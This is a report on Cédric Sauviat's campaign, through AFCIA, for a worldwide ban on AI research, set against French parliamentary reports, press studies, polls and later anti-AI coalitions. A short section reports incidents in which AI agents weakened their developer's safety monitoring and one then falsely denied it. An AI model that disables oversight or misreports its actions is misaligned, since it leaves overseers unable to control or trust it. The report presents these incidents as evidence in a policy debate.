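# Cédric Sauviat in the French media: his public case against artificial intelligence

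## The founding of AFCIA and Sauviat's first media appearances

Cédric Sauviat is a French engineer and company head who campaigns against artificial intelligence. He was president of the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle (AFCIA), a lobbying group that filed its statutes in July 2015 and sought a worldwide legal ban on AI research. He met two members of the French parliament in that role in November 2016, and later wrote a book against AI with Marie David, an engineer who sat on the association's board. The campaign began more than seven years before ChatGPT was released, when the French debate about AI focused on self-driving cars, a program that had beaten a champion at Go, and open letters from scientists.

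Little biographical information about Sauviat is public. The publisher's description of Sauviat and David's *Intelligence artificielle* says both graduated from the École polytechnique, a state engineering school whose alumni hold many senior posts in French industry and administration. It calls Sauviat a *chef d'entreprise* (head of a company) but does not name the company. David had run big data and AI teams in banking and insurance, while the description mentions no comparable work by Sauviat. It says he had campaigned for several years for a debate on the consequences of AI, a much milder goal than AFCIA's own.

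AFCIA is easily confused with AFIA (Association française pour l'intelligence artificielle), the learned society of French AI researchers, which was on the opposite side of the debate.

### What AFCIA asked for

*Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017) is the fullest document on the association's early days. OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices, commissioned this report on AI from the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot. According to the report, AFCIA filed its statutes on 18 July 2015 with Sauviat as president. The report lists David as a board member by November 2016, but it names no other founder and gives no membership figure. French law lets two people form an association, so the filing doesn't indicate AFCIA's size.

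AFCIA was founded in a year of public warnings about AI. In January 2015, some 700 researchers and entrepreneurs signed an open letter on the potential dangers of AI that called for ethical rules, and more than 5,000 people added their names within a year. In July, at the opening of an international AI conference in Buenos Aires, more than a thousand signatories of a second letter called for a ban on killer robots. AFCIA went further than either letter because it wanted to close a field of research.

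AFCIA's position, as quoted by de Ganay and Gillot, was that any scientific research aimed at creating artificial organisms of more than human intelligence was "illegitimate and dangerous", and that humanity could escape a dire future only through "the legal prohibition of research in artificial intelligence on a worldwide scale". The association defined itself as a lobby and aimed to obtain this prohibition from the public authorities.

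In the quoted statement, AFCIA called for a worldwide legal ban on AI research. It made no demands about the use, sale, or funding of existing systems, although a ban on research would have cut off much of the funding. This sets AFCIA apart from some later French campaigns, such as the Hiatus coalition, which opposes the mass deployment of AI in La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (2025).

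The two halves of the statement differ in scope. The first condemns only research that aims at superhuman intelligence, while the second would outlaw all AI research. A laboratory working on machine translation could have continued under the narrow ban, but the broad one would have closed it and most neighbouring laboratories. An inventory that de Ganay and Gillot reproduce counts close to 300 people in laboratories linked to the CNRS, the national research agency, with specialities including language processing, robotics and aids for disabled people. AFCIA may have thought the narrow ban unenforceable without the broad one, since the same techniques can serve both kinds of research. That argument would be coherent, but it does not appear in the passages that de Ganay and Gillot quote.

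### The objection about a ban in one country

If France alone had outlawed AI research, the work would have continued elsewhere and French researchers would have left to join it. France would have lost its laboratories and whatever influence they gave it, without delaying the danger that AFCIA feared.

De Ganay and Gillot supply most of the facts behind this objection, though they do not direct it at AFCIA. They describe a field dominated by private research, where American companies lead and Chinese ones may join them. De Ganay told OPECST that North American and Chinese multinationals were already plundering researchers from French laboratories. In the first of the report's fifteen proposals, he and Gillot warn against overly strong legal constraints on AI research and add that any constraints should preferably be European or international rather than national.

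AFCIA's demand partly answers the objection, because the association called for a worldwide ban from the start. De Ganay and Gillot record no exchange with Sauviat on this point, and no reply by him from these years has been found elsewhere. It is therefore unknown how he would have answered a minister who offered him a French ban as a first step.

A worldwide ban would solve the problem of relocation, but the states with the largest AI industries would have to agree to it, and they had the most to give up. A French lobby has little direct influence on the American or Chinese governments. Realistically, it could have hoped at most for France to sponsor a treaty.

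That idea had some precedent, since governments have sometimes outlawed a scientific practice across borders before it became common. When OPECST debated the report in March 2017, its president, Jean-Yves Le Déaut, cited the Oviedo Convention, an international agreement on biology and medicine whose Article 13 forbids changes to the human genome that would pass to descendants. He asked whether the time had come to extend this type of agreement, and whether UNESCO might take on international supervision. Le Déaut wanted machines to stay under human control but did not propose banning AI research.

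The comparison has limits that weaken AFCIA's case. The Oviedo Convention binds only the states that ratify it, so it does not stop work elsewhere. Altering a human embryo's genome is also a fairly specific act, whereas AI, as de Ganay and Gillot define it, covers many technologies whose common feature is the use of algorithms. A treaty against "research in artificial intelligence" would have had to define where ordinary computer science ended, and the quoted text does not help with that.

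### The parliamentary hearing of November 2016

De Ganay and Gillot met Sauviat and David in Paris on 24 November 2016. Their list of interviews for that day also includes Max Dauchet, who chaired a commission on the ethics of digital research, and Flora Fischer, who led a working group on AI for Cigref, a network of large companies. The list identifies Sauviat as an engineer and the president of AFCIA.

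Two months later, on 19 January 2017, OPECST held a day of open hearings at the Senate. The 29 listed participants include Yves Demazeau, the president of AFIA; representatives of Google France and Facebook; the head of a joint research centre between Microsoft and the public institute Inria; and the junior minister for digital affairs. Neither Sauviat nor David is listed. The rapporteurs had heard the case for a ban in a private interview but left its best-known advocates off the programme of the public debate. No reason for their absence appears in the list, which includes people with other kinds of ethical and social concerns, among them the psychiatrist Serge Tisseron and the head of the data protection authority.

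In a single sentence, they judged Sauviat's discourse well constructed but his analyses excessive, even unfounded. The same sentence presents those analyses as a sign of a certain climate of anxiety, since France was apparently the only country with such an association. The French verb is in the conditional, which French writers use for claims they have not checked. A footnote describes AFCIA's website, which used stills from the films *Metropolis* and *The Matrix* as wallpaper, as edifying reading. Another mentions "other technophobic associations", such as the collective Pièces et main-d'œuvre, which implies that AFCIA is technophobic too.

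The passage on AFCIA appears in a section on the "catastrophist" images of AI that, in the rapporteurs' view, made it harder for the public to accept research. AFCIA is fourth in a list of five recent events that might seem to stress the risks, alongside a fatal crash in a Tesla, a minor accident involving a Google car, a Microsoft chatbot that turned racist within hours, and the media interventions and open letters of 2015. The passage gives AFCIA's aim in the association's own words and the rapporteurs' opinion of its president, but not what Sauviat argued in the interview.

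De Ganay and Gillot were just as dismissive of the January 2015 letter and its hundreds of scientific and business signatories as they were of Sauviat. In the four-page summary of their report, they wrote that no serious argument supported the letter. They ruled out superintelligence as a risk in the short or medium term, called its long-term reality uncertain, and described talk of its imminence as fantasy. Gillot went further in committee, blaming the public's difficulty in accepting AI largely on mistaken catastrophist visions spread by "ignorant people". OPECST adopted the report unanimously on 14 March 2017. Its last proposal calls for vigilance about spectacular and alarmist uses of the idea of AI, and de Ganay suggested that journalism schools also needed to hear this message.

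### Was he a radical outlier?

According to the publisher's promotional description, Sauviat speaks "regularly" in the media about AI, but the description names no newspaper, station or programme. Open web searches have found no interview, op-ed or broadcast from before the book with a known date and outlet. These searches cover French press and radio archives poorly, so he may still have appeared there. Without headlines, journalists' labels, invited opponents, column lengths or airtime to examine, this record can neither confirm nor refute the claim that journalists cast him as a radical outlier.

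Sauviat's unease about AI was common in France, but the polls don't show how many people shared his wish to ban research on it. De Ganay and Gillot cite a survey by the polling firm IFOP in which 65% of French respondents were anxious about the growing autonomy of machines, while 67% saw AI's value for individual and collective well-being. The government compared the 65% with figures of 36% for Britain and 22% for the United States. In a second poll, by Odoxa in May 2016, 50% saw AI as a cause for fear and 49% as an opportunity. Neither poll covered a ban, which people worried about machines may not have wanted. The economist Jacques Attali, a familiar figure of the French establishment, did want a halt. At the end of 2016 he called for a moratorium on AI technologies, which surprised de Ganay. A moratorium is temporary, however, while AFCIA's statement sets no end date.

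Tsimpoukis studied press coverage of AI more broadly in *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, collecting 13,795 articles that nine French national newspapers published between January 2012 and June 2022, along with about 3.6 million posts on X and 63,213 on Facebook. The search terms were "intelligence artificielle" and "deep learning", plus the hashtag #AI on X. Software split the texts into segments and grouped the segments by words that tended to occur together. Tsimpoukis treats each group as a frame, a particular way of presenting the subject. A second program extracted the names of people and organisations from the newspaper articles and mapped which ones appeared together most often.

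In the study, Tsimpoukis identifies 2015, the year AFCIA was founded, as the turning point when French newspapers began to frame AI as a risk, and links the change to an open letter on autonomous weapons and to famous figures such as Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Editors therefore already recognised the subject Sauviat was campaigning on, but readers heard about the danger of AI through people who, unlike him, were celebrities or eminent scientists.

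The press appears to have been less receptive in the years that followed. Between 2016 and 2019, frames about government announcements, conferences and support for start-ups made up 22.55% of the press corpus. Another 18% concerned the international economy of AI and the large American and Chinese technology companies. Four clusters of names dominated the coverage: technology companies and their chiefs, French and European politicians, carmakers, and the defence and aerospace industry. Tsimpoukis notes similar findings abroad, including those of Brennen and colleagues, who found that industry announcements dominated British coverage.

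Someone who wanted AI research outlawed belonged to none of those clusters. He would probably have appeared in such coverage as an exception, perhaps as the dissenting voice at the end of an article about somebody else's plans, but a count of frequent names cannot show how reporters treated someone they rarely mentioned. The selection of titles also matters, since two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*, account for half of the articles, while the left-wing *L'Humanité* contributes 268. The press corpus contains no radio, television or magazines, so it would not include a debate on France Culture or a profile in *L'Express*. Tsimpoukis also finds critical voices in the French discussion, notably on facial recognition, but that dispute is about how the police and others use a technology, whereas AFCIA objected to the research itself.

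## The book "La nouvelle barbarie" and the arguments Sauviat took to the press

Sauviat wrote *Intelligence artificielle : La nouvelle barbarie* ("the new barbarism") with Marie David. The publisher's description opens with everyday software, such as geolocation, automatic email replies and shopping offers matched to a customer's tastes, rather than the superhuman machines that AFCIA had warned about. In it, the publisher acknowledges that AI sometimes outperforms people, but doesn't mention a ban on research.

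Searches have found no library record for the book, and the bookseller's listing that carries the description gives neither a publisher nor a date. According to the description, Sauviat had already campaigned "for several years", which points to 2017 or later. The description was probably written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, since a publisher writing after that would be unlikely to use automatic email replies to show what AI could do.

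David brought the professional experience, having run data teams at banks and insurers. These companies use statistical models to decide who gets a loan or what a policy costs, so she could have described firsthand how a score comes to replace somebody's judgement. The publisher doesn't indicate which author wrote which part.

Searches of the open web, which were far from exhaustive, also found no interview, op-ed or review that accompanied the book. It is therefore unknown which author spoke to journalists or how reviewers judged the case. The remaining source is a short, undated sales text for the book, which has two authors, so none of its wording can be attributed to Sauviat himself. Any answers he gave to the usual objections are also missing.

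### What the barbarism is

The publisher's central charge is philosophical. The publisher argues that AI promotes an equivalence between human beings and machines. If the two are equivalent, thinking can happen without anyone to do it, which the publisher calls *une pensée sans sujet*, a thought without a subject. The publisher concludes that AI denies subjectivity, the fact that things look and feel a certain way to someone, because this account of thinking leaves it out.

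The word "barbarism" appears only in the title, so linking it to this argument is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A society that saw its members as slow computers would have little reason to care how they experienced a verdict or a diagnosis, and it could be barbarous in that sense even if all its machines worked perfectly.

Similar complaints are much older than AFCIA. In a footnote about the association, de Ganay and Gillot linked other groups they considered technophobic to writers such as Jacques Ellul, Ivan Illich and Georges Bernanos, all critics of industrial technology. It is not known whether Sauviat drew on any of these writers.

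The argument is weakest at its first step. A programmer can write software that plays chess without believing that it resembles a human player in any other way. The technique alone doesn't commit anyone to the view that people and machines are equivalent, so the two authors would need evidence about how engineers, managers and advertisers think of AI. Researchers also don't agree on a definition of intelligence, which makes it hard to say what a person and a machine would have to share to be equivalent.

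A 2025 essay in the online journal La Vie des idées draws on Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of science. Canguilhem argued that expressions such as "artificial intelligence" began as metaphors that scientists legitimately used to aid research. He argued that advertising then turned them into commonplaces, which hid decision-makers behind the anonymity of the machine.

Canguilhem shared the book's suspicion of the comparison between minds and machines, but he thought the comparison was harmful because it let decision-makers escape notice. By his standard, the publisher's description repeats the mistake, because it has AI challenging "Man" as if it were a rival with a will of its own. The essay in La Vie des idées also rejects the idea that an algorithmic consciousness is coming, and treats the change as a new industrial revolution. Sauviat and David could accept this and keep their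 main point about thought without a subject, since nobody is conscious of having such a thought.

### Work and passivity

The argument about work builds on the one about equivalence. According to the publisher, AI imitates people in areas essential to life in society, such as justice, medicine and the organisation of work, and sometimes outperforms them. People therefore risk becoming passive, and relations between them risk being destroyed. The argument also depends on a premise the publisher leaves out, that people stop exercising a skill or a responsibility once a machine can take it over.

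The publisher's description mentions "the organisation of work" but not unemployment. The phrase suggests software that draws up schedules, hands out tasks or rates performance, and an employee can keep a job while losing any say in how to do it. The book itself may also predict job losses.

The publisher gives no details of the medical example, but a French case from the same period shows how the harm might come about. De Ganay and Gillot describe CardioLogs Technologies, a company founded in 2014 whose software interprets electrocardiograms, the recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in real time. A cardiologist who used to read every trace might now only confirm the software's reading. After some years, the cardiologist would have less practice at reading traces unaided and be less confident about overruling the software. The patient would receive a result that no doctor had really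 thought about, and would have less to discuss with the doctor.

De Ganay and Gillot, by contrast, thought the same product was not taking over cardiologists' work at that stage. They said it allowed closer monitoring of at-risk and chronically ill patients, who might get more medical attention than before. Jean-Noël Barrot, then the minister responsible for the digital transition, told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that AI was already saving lives by detecting cancers very early. He said it had also sped up the search for treatments and vaccines, as with Covid-19.

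These replies concern medical results, and the publisher concedes that the new services are efficient and sometimes useful. Doctors can become more passive while their patients live longer, and most patients would probably accept that. The argument is therefore weak in medicine unless the loss of skill eventually leads to worse care. It is stronger in justice, because a defendant may reasonably want another person to hear the case and answer for the decision, even if software could predict the outcome just as well.

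The claim about human relations is harder to support. De Ganay and Gillot cite the sociologist Dominique Cardon, whose work suggests that social networks enrich the offline social lives of their young enthusiasts more than they impoverish them. But social networks connect people, whereas the book's examples involve software replacing a judge or a doctor. The rapporteurs also mention a 2016 Canadian study that links social media with rapid, superficial thinking, which is closer to the passivity that worried the publisher.

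The employment figures from 2026 are mainly relevant to the claim about job losses. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

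Both results fit a narrow version of the claim, in which AI makes it harder for beginners to enter certain occupations. Neither supports the idea that machines have already put many people out of work, and hiring figures can't show whether those still employed have become passive. Hiring and passivity may be linked, since a profession that trains fewer beginners will later have fewer experienced people able to check a machine's work, but it will take years to see whether that happens.

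The premise that machines can outperform people has held up better. Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician and former deputy, warned of the "replacement" of mathematicians by AI in an interview reported by Dufeigneux (2026) in *IA : les mathématiciens ont été « naïfs » regrette aujourd’hui Cedric Villani*. He admitted that scientists had been somewhat naive.

### Which loss of control?

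People can lose control of AI because a system escapes its makers' direction, or because they hand decisions over to it. AFCIA's statement refers to superhuman organisms and a dire future for humanity, which suggests the first, although the quoted passages do not explain how the disaster would happen. The book's publisher writes about passive people and a weakened democracy, which concerns the second. Sauviat was therefore associated with both ideas, but no text in his own words makes clear how he understood either.

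De Ganay and Gillot quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who gave a fuller version of the argument that AI could escape human control. Humans evolve slowly, he argued, so they could not compete with a complete artificial intelligence and would be overtaken. In a heading, the rapporteurs dismiss such forecasts as a dystopian prophecy that nobody can demonstrate scientifically. That is a fair complaint about anyone who announces a date, but it does little to show that the danger is unreal, since nobody could demonstrate in advance that a machine that did not yet exist would stay under control either.

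By 2026 there was some direct evidence. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Later that month OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then produced a false denial, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026). OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but it had no explanation it found satisfactory.

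OpenAI also issued a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Épisode 142- Enquête approfondie*, the presenters of the French-language podcast I.A. Café asked whether the attack revealed a collective of autonomous agents or a cybersecurity problem at OpenAI. The answer matters for Sauviat's case because a security failure calls for better barriers around the agents, while real autonomy would give more support to those who want the research stopped.

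These incidents support only a modest claim about escape, that agents sometimes act against their developers' intentions. They fall well short of AFCIA's dire future, which implies an irreversible loss of control. In France, even specialists who take the danger seriously may not support AFCIA's remedy. Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne Université, warned of major risks if there are no guardrails, according to *Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs* (Jourdin, 2026).

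A crash in May 2016 had already illustrated the argument about deference, though de Ganay and Gillot used it for the opposite purpose. A Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The American road safety agency cleared the company and pointed to human factors, because the driver should have had his hands on the wheel and had seven seconds to see the lorry. The rapporteurs added that this was the first death in more than 209 million kilometres on autopilot, compared with one every 152 million kilometres for all vehicles in the United States.

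One death is too little evidence to show that autopilot was safer. The agency's finding also fits the book's argument well, since the human error seems to have been trusting the machine. The driver had nothing to do for most of the journey, yet was expected to take over at the critical moment.

People have always delegated decisions, however, and a passenger who trusts a pilot has not lost control in any worrying sense. People keep control as long as somebody can check a decision and reverse it. De Ganay and Gillot wanted transparent algorithms for this reason, and called for basic research into deep learning systems whose workings even specialists cannot follow. AFCIA's ban on all AI research would have stopped that work too.

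Escape and deference can also occur together. An agent needs access to a company's monitoring to weaken it, so OpenAI's two cases raise the question of how much access its staff had already handed over.

### Who gains from AI

The publisher says that people get some useful services in return for these risks, while the profits go mainly to the "GAFA" (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon). It also says that society is becoming less stable and democracy is losing its foundations.

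Parliament's rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, had called Sauviat's analyses excessive, but they agreed with much of this. They wrote that a few companies held a "dominant and monopolistic" position, and that each was racing to lead in AI to profit from the resulting dominance. They named more companies than the publisher had, including Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese groups Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. But they concluded that Europe should build large AI companies, that public research should regain ground from private research, and that investment should go to socially useful work.

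Their proposals expose a gap in the book's argument. If the problem is that too few companies profit from AI, a government can tax them, break them up or pay for alternatives. To justify refusing the technology, Sauviat and David would have to show that AI concentrates power whoever builds it, perhaps because the best systems need huge amounts of data and computing. The publisher offers no such argument. Profits are also an incomplete measure of who benefits, since a driver who uses a free map gains something that company accounts don't record.

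AFCIA's proposed ban on research might have made matters worse. Because it did not cover existing products, it would have protected the companies already selling them from new competitors.

The publisher does not explain how democracy would suffer. The warning appears in the same sentence as those about passivity and ruined human relations, so it may mean that citizens who let machines decide for them lose the habit of judging for themselves. Unease about everyday algorithms was widespread. In a January 2017 IFOP survey for the CNIL, the French data protection authority, 64% of respondents saw algorithms as more of a threat because of the personal data they accumulate, and 57% thought algorithms narrowed the choices on offer. More than half did not know exactly what an algorithm was. But 51% of respondents aged 18 to 24 saw algorithms as an opportunity instead.

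### Whether AI can be refused

The publisher ends by denying that AI is progress like any other or an irrevocable direction of history. The reasoning is presumably that people choose to develop and adopt a technology, so they can also decline it. Talk of inevitability hides that choice and discourages people from making it.

Claims that AI was inevitable were easy to find. Brian Krzanich, then head of the chipmaker Intel, called AI the next tidal wave in computing and the next major turning point in human history, a remark that de Ganay and Gillot quote with some approval. Comparing AI to a tidal wave implies that the public has no say in it, and Intel stood to benefit by selling the processors.

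*L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux* (2025), the founding manifesto of Hiatus, a coalition against the mass deployment of AI, makes a similar complaint. It objects to the idea that AI must bring progress as long as someone attends to certain risks, and to the demand that all of society adapt. Bortzmeyer (2025), a French network engineer who generally agrees with the coalition's organisations, replied that the manifesto missed its target because it gave AI too large a role. This criticism applies more strongly to the book's publisher, who blames a single technology for passive citizens, ruined relationships and a failing democracy.

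De Ganay and Gillot compared the fears about AI with those that greeted the internet in the 1990s. They admitted that some of the earlier fears had proved partly justified, but opposed applying the precautionary principle in a way that would block research. The comparison supports their case less than they suggest, because if some of the fears about the internet were sound, people might have done well to reject parts of it while they still could.

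Being able to refuse AI doesn't settle how much of it people should refuse. A court can decline to use software in sentencing, and a hospital can insist that a doctor read every scan. Neither decision requires closing a laboratory or getting the American and Chinese governments to agree. The argument that AI isn't inevitable therefore works best for local refusals like these, and AFCIA needs a separate argument for a worldwide halt.

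## Sauviat and the French debate since ChatGPT

Open web searches up to early December 2026 found no public comment by Sauviat or AFCIA on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code). The searches combined his name or the association's with terms such as ChatGPT, 2023, the book and OPECST. It is therefore unknown whether he still wants a worldwide ban on AI research, or whether chatbots have changed his reasons for wanting one.

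He may well have spoken anyway. There were only eight searches, and none paired his name with either of two events that might have led a journalist to call him. The first was an open letter in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The second was the world summit on AI that France hosted in Paris in February 2025. The searches would also have missed most radio interviews and paywalled articles. The sales description of Sauviat and David's book probably predates ChatGPT, so it can't show what he has said since.

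No mention of Sauviat has turned up in parliament's later work either. In July 2023 the governing bodies of the two chambers asked OPECST to study generative AI. According to the summary published by the Sénat, the office compared France's AI strategy with nearly 20 others and analysed about ten projects for governing AI worldwide. It was still somewhat impatient with alarm about AI, and wrote of irrational anxieties as well as excessive hopes.

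In 2017, de Ganay and Gillot had dismissed talk of imminent superintelligence as fantasy. By December 2026, AFCIA's questions had reached the Senate's television channel, Public Sénat. Jourdin reported that an episode of *Longue Vue* that month was devoted to whether AI could escape its creators, whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and who would hold power in a world dominated by AI. The guest was Laurence Devillers, the Sorbonne professor who warns about a lack of guardrails. Editors looking for someone worried about AI could now find one inside the profession, which may have made an outsider such as Sauviat less useful to them.

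### Limits on use

The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net announced the Hiatus coalition shortly before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, and promised joint actions over the following months to turn its manifesto into policy. The 22 initial signatories include the presidents of a magistrates' union, a lawyers' union and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. Neither Sauviat nor AFCIA is among them, and no source found for this report links him to the coalition or to the later campaigns for a ban or a slowdown.

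Hiatus bases its case mainly on harm that AI is already doing. Its members object to the mining, water and energy that computer chips and data centres require, and to the exploitation of the workers who maintain the systems, particularly in poorer countries. They argue that AI worsens discrimination, strips workers of their skills and gives managers more control over them. They see the European Union's AI Act as a way of promoting a market under the guise of regulation.

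The Hiatus coalition demands democratic control of AI and "a drastic limitation of its uses". It accepts that some applications may serve the general interest, so a hospital could presumably keep a program that helped its patients, whereas AFCIA's ban would have applied to the laboratory that wrote the program, whatever its purpose. Hiatus doesn't list the uses it wants to end, however, or say how to tell them from those worth keeping, so a government could give up very little and still claim to have met the demand.

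Members of Hiatus also answer the objection that a country that holds back alone will fall behind. They argue that Europe will probably never catch up with the United States and China, so the race is already lost and policies meant to keep Europe in it are absurd. This argument is weak, because a country that is behind can fall further behind and can still profit from tools that others invent.

However, Hiatus needs the argument less than AFCIA did, because a limit on use takes effect in the country that adopts it. If French courts stop using a program, it no longer affects French defendants, whatever happens in California. A French ban on research would have no such local effect.

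In 2024, critics of the government's AI commission had made a more modest complaint in a counter-report, which accused the commission of ignoring risks. A government could answer that criticism by studying those risks, without halting research or withdrawing any product.

### Opposition to AI as such

The collective Pièces et main d'œuvre, which de Ganay and Gillot had grouped with AFCIA as technophobic, rejects AI altogether. In *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the collective introduces an essay by Cédric Mulet-Marquis, a secondary school teacher, and describes AI as a machine for making people stupid.

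Mulet-Marquis deliberately leaves out much of what Hiatus objects to. He says the plunder of personal data and artists' work, ecological damage and mass surveillance would be enough to rule out the unlimited spread of AI, but argues that the main dangers would remain even if all three disappeared by magic. He also refuses to discuss how good the systems are or will become. In his view, a technical debate leaves the decision to experts and allows the public to discuss only how to apply AI, when people should be able to ask whether they are for or against it.

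Sauviat worries most that people will stop thinking for themselves. His pupils already use AI to write their homework, which he says has made such homework pointless. He expects minds that hand every task to a machine to weaken, as bodies do without exercise. He thinks people will give up their autonomy gladly, without coercion or computers seizing power, as drivers already do when they follow a satnav without considering another route. In the end, he believes, they won't understand that there was anything to defend.

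In this account, people lose control by deferring to machines, which is very close to the passivity that Sauviat and David's publisher describes. Like the publisher, Mulet-Marquis also denies that history has a direction that makes AI inevitable. His homework example is a good one, because a pupil who copies out an answer has plainly skipped the exercise. His satnav example is weaker, because it shows only that people defer to machines about routes, and someone who does that may still argue with a doctor or a politician.

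He disagrees with AFCIA about superhuman AI. He regards warnings of an AI that supplants or exterminates humanity as manipulation, because they make everything short of extermination look harmless or even desirable. AFCIA's own statement, which describes superhuman organisms and a dire future, would be open to the same criticism. But a warning can be convenient for the industry and still be correct, so this criticism is little help in judging whether the danger is real.

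Mulet-Marquis is equally scornful of petitions for a moratorium, which he calls a diversion. He asks what problem a delay of one, five or ten years would solve. AFCIA's proposed ban avoids this objection because it has no end date. But later in the essay he says it would be good to stop certain kinds of research "at least for a time", such as laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous. He doesn't explain why a temporary halt would be worthwhile there but useless for AI. He also defends restricting or banning the use of AI against the complaint that this would violate the freedom of research, but he doesn't set out the law he wants.

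The philosopher Éric Sadin has raised related concerns. He initiated a "counter-summit" on AI in Paris in February 2025, at the same time as the official summit, according to the publisher's note for his book *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (2025). It is unknown whether Sauviat attended. Sadin's publisher says a new stage of AI began with the launch of ChatGPT, and that people have since asked machines to take over their most fundamental faculties, starting with the production of language. Sauviat and David's publisher had objected to a "thought without a subject" when automatic email replies were still a good example of AI. A chatbot that writes an essay illustrates the idea much better.

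### Stopping the most powerful systems

Outside France, one half of AFCIA's position has gained eminent supporters. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it.

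AFCIA had condemned research aimed at more than human intelligence ten years earlier. That position is no longer eccentric, but its call for a ban on all AI research still is. The prohibition that Hinton and Bengio endorsed would let most AI research continue, and even the forbidden work could resume once the two conditions were met. Hiatus and Mulet-Marquis don't ask for a total ban either.

The narrower ban still has the old problem that the same techniques can serve both ordinary research and research on superintelligence. This is now harder to solve because companies build general systems that can translate, write software and help with AI research, and a regulator can't tell from a project's stated purpose whether it will lead to superintelligence.

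Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, wants to slow the most advanced work without a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators stationed inside the laboratories. Governments could block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

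A government with that power could stop a particular project, which goes well beyond what de Ganay and Gillot recommended when they warned against overly strong legal constraints on research. But under Amodei's approach, work would continue unless the authorities objected, whereas AFCIA would have made it illegal from the outset.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in the rules. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can usually bear the cost of audits and delays more easily than small ones. But the tests or the waiting period could still reduce the danger, even if they also benefit Amodei.

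### How much support a ban has in France

Make.org, a French platform for online consultations, asked the public in 2025 how AI could improve French people's lives while limiting the risks. According to *Dialogue national IA*, which presents the results, 33,922 people took part, submitting 1,025 proposals and casting 102,236 votes. The organisers grouped similar proposals into twelve popular ideas and four controversial ones.

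"Strictly limit or ban the use of AI" was one of the controversial ideas. The 16 proposals under this idea received on average 45% of votes in favour, 38% against and 17% neutral. Proposals to use AI to help pupils with their schoolwork divided voters similarly, with 46% in favour and 34% against.

Participants agreed far more about keeping people in charge. The 25 proposals on human control and decision-making averaged 78% in favour. They included limits on use to protect free will and human skills. Sauviat and David's book raises a similar worry, which was popular when the proposed remedy was supervision. Seven other proposals, on regulating AI internationally, averaged 75%.

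The 45% average is a poor measure of support for a ban. Some of the 16 proposals would only restrict AI in certain settings, such as schools and social networks, or limit it to essential purposes. The organisers' method also affected the average. They drew the controversial ideas from proposals with at most 55% of votes in favour and at least 20% against, and put proposals that more than 60% of voters opposed in a separate category. The average would therefore have excluded a very popular restriction or a very unpopular ban.

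The participants were also volunteers, who probably had stronger views on AI than other people. The organisers compared participants' age, sex and region with those of the French population, but a match on all three would not rule out this difference in opinion. The question may also have discouraged outright opponents, since it was based on the assumption that AI could improve people's lives.

A survey by the polling firm OpinionWay avoids some of these problems because respondents did not have to seek it out. The Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety group, commissioned it and published the results in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*. Only 8% of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it temporarily. The group says distrust of the race for more powerful AI crosses party lines.

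These figures suggest that many people in France want AI to slow down. They don't show how many wanted a pause, because the 42% covers both a pause and a sharp slowdown. The group campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it had an interest in the result. Some of the 42% might also oppose a permanent ban on research.
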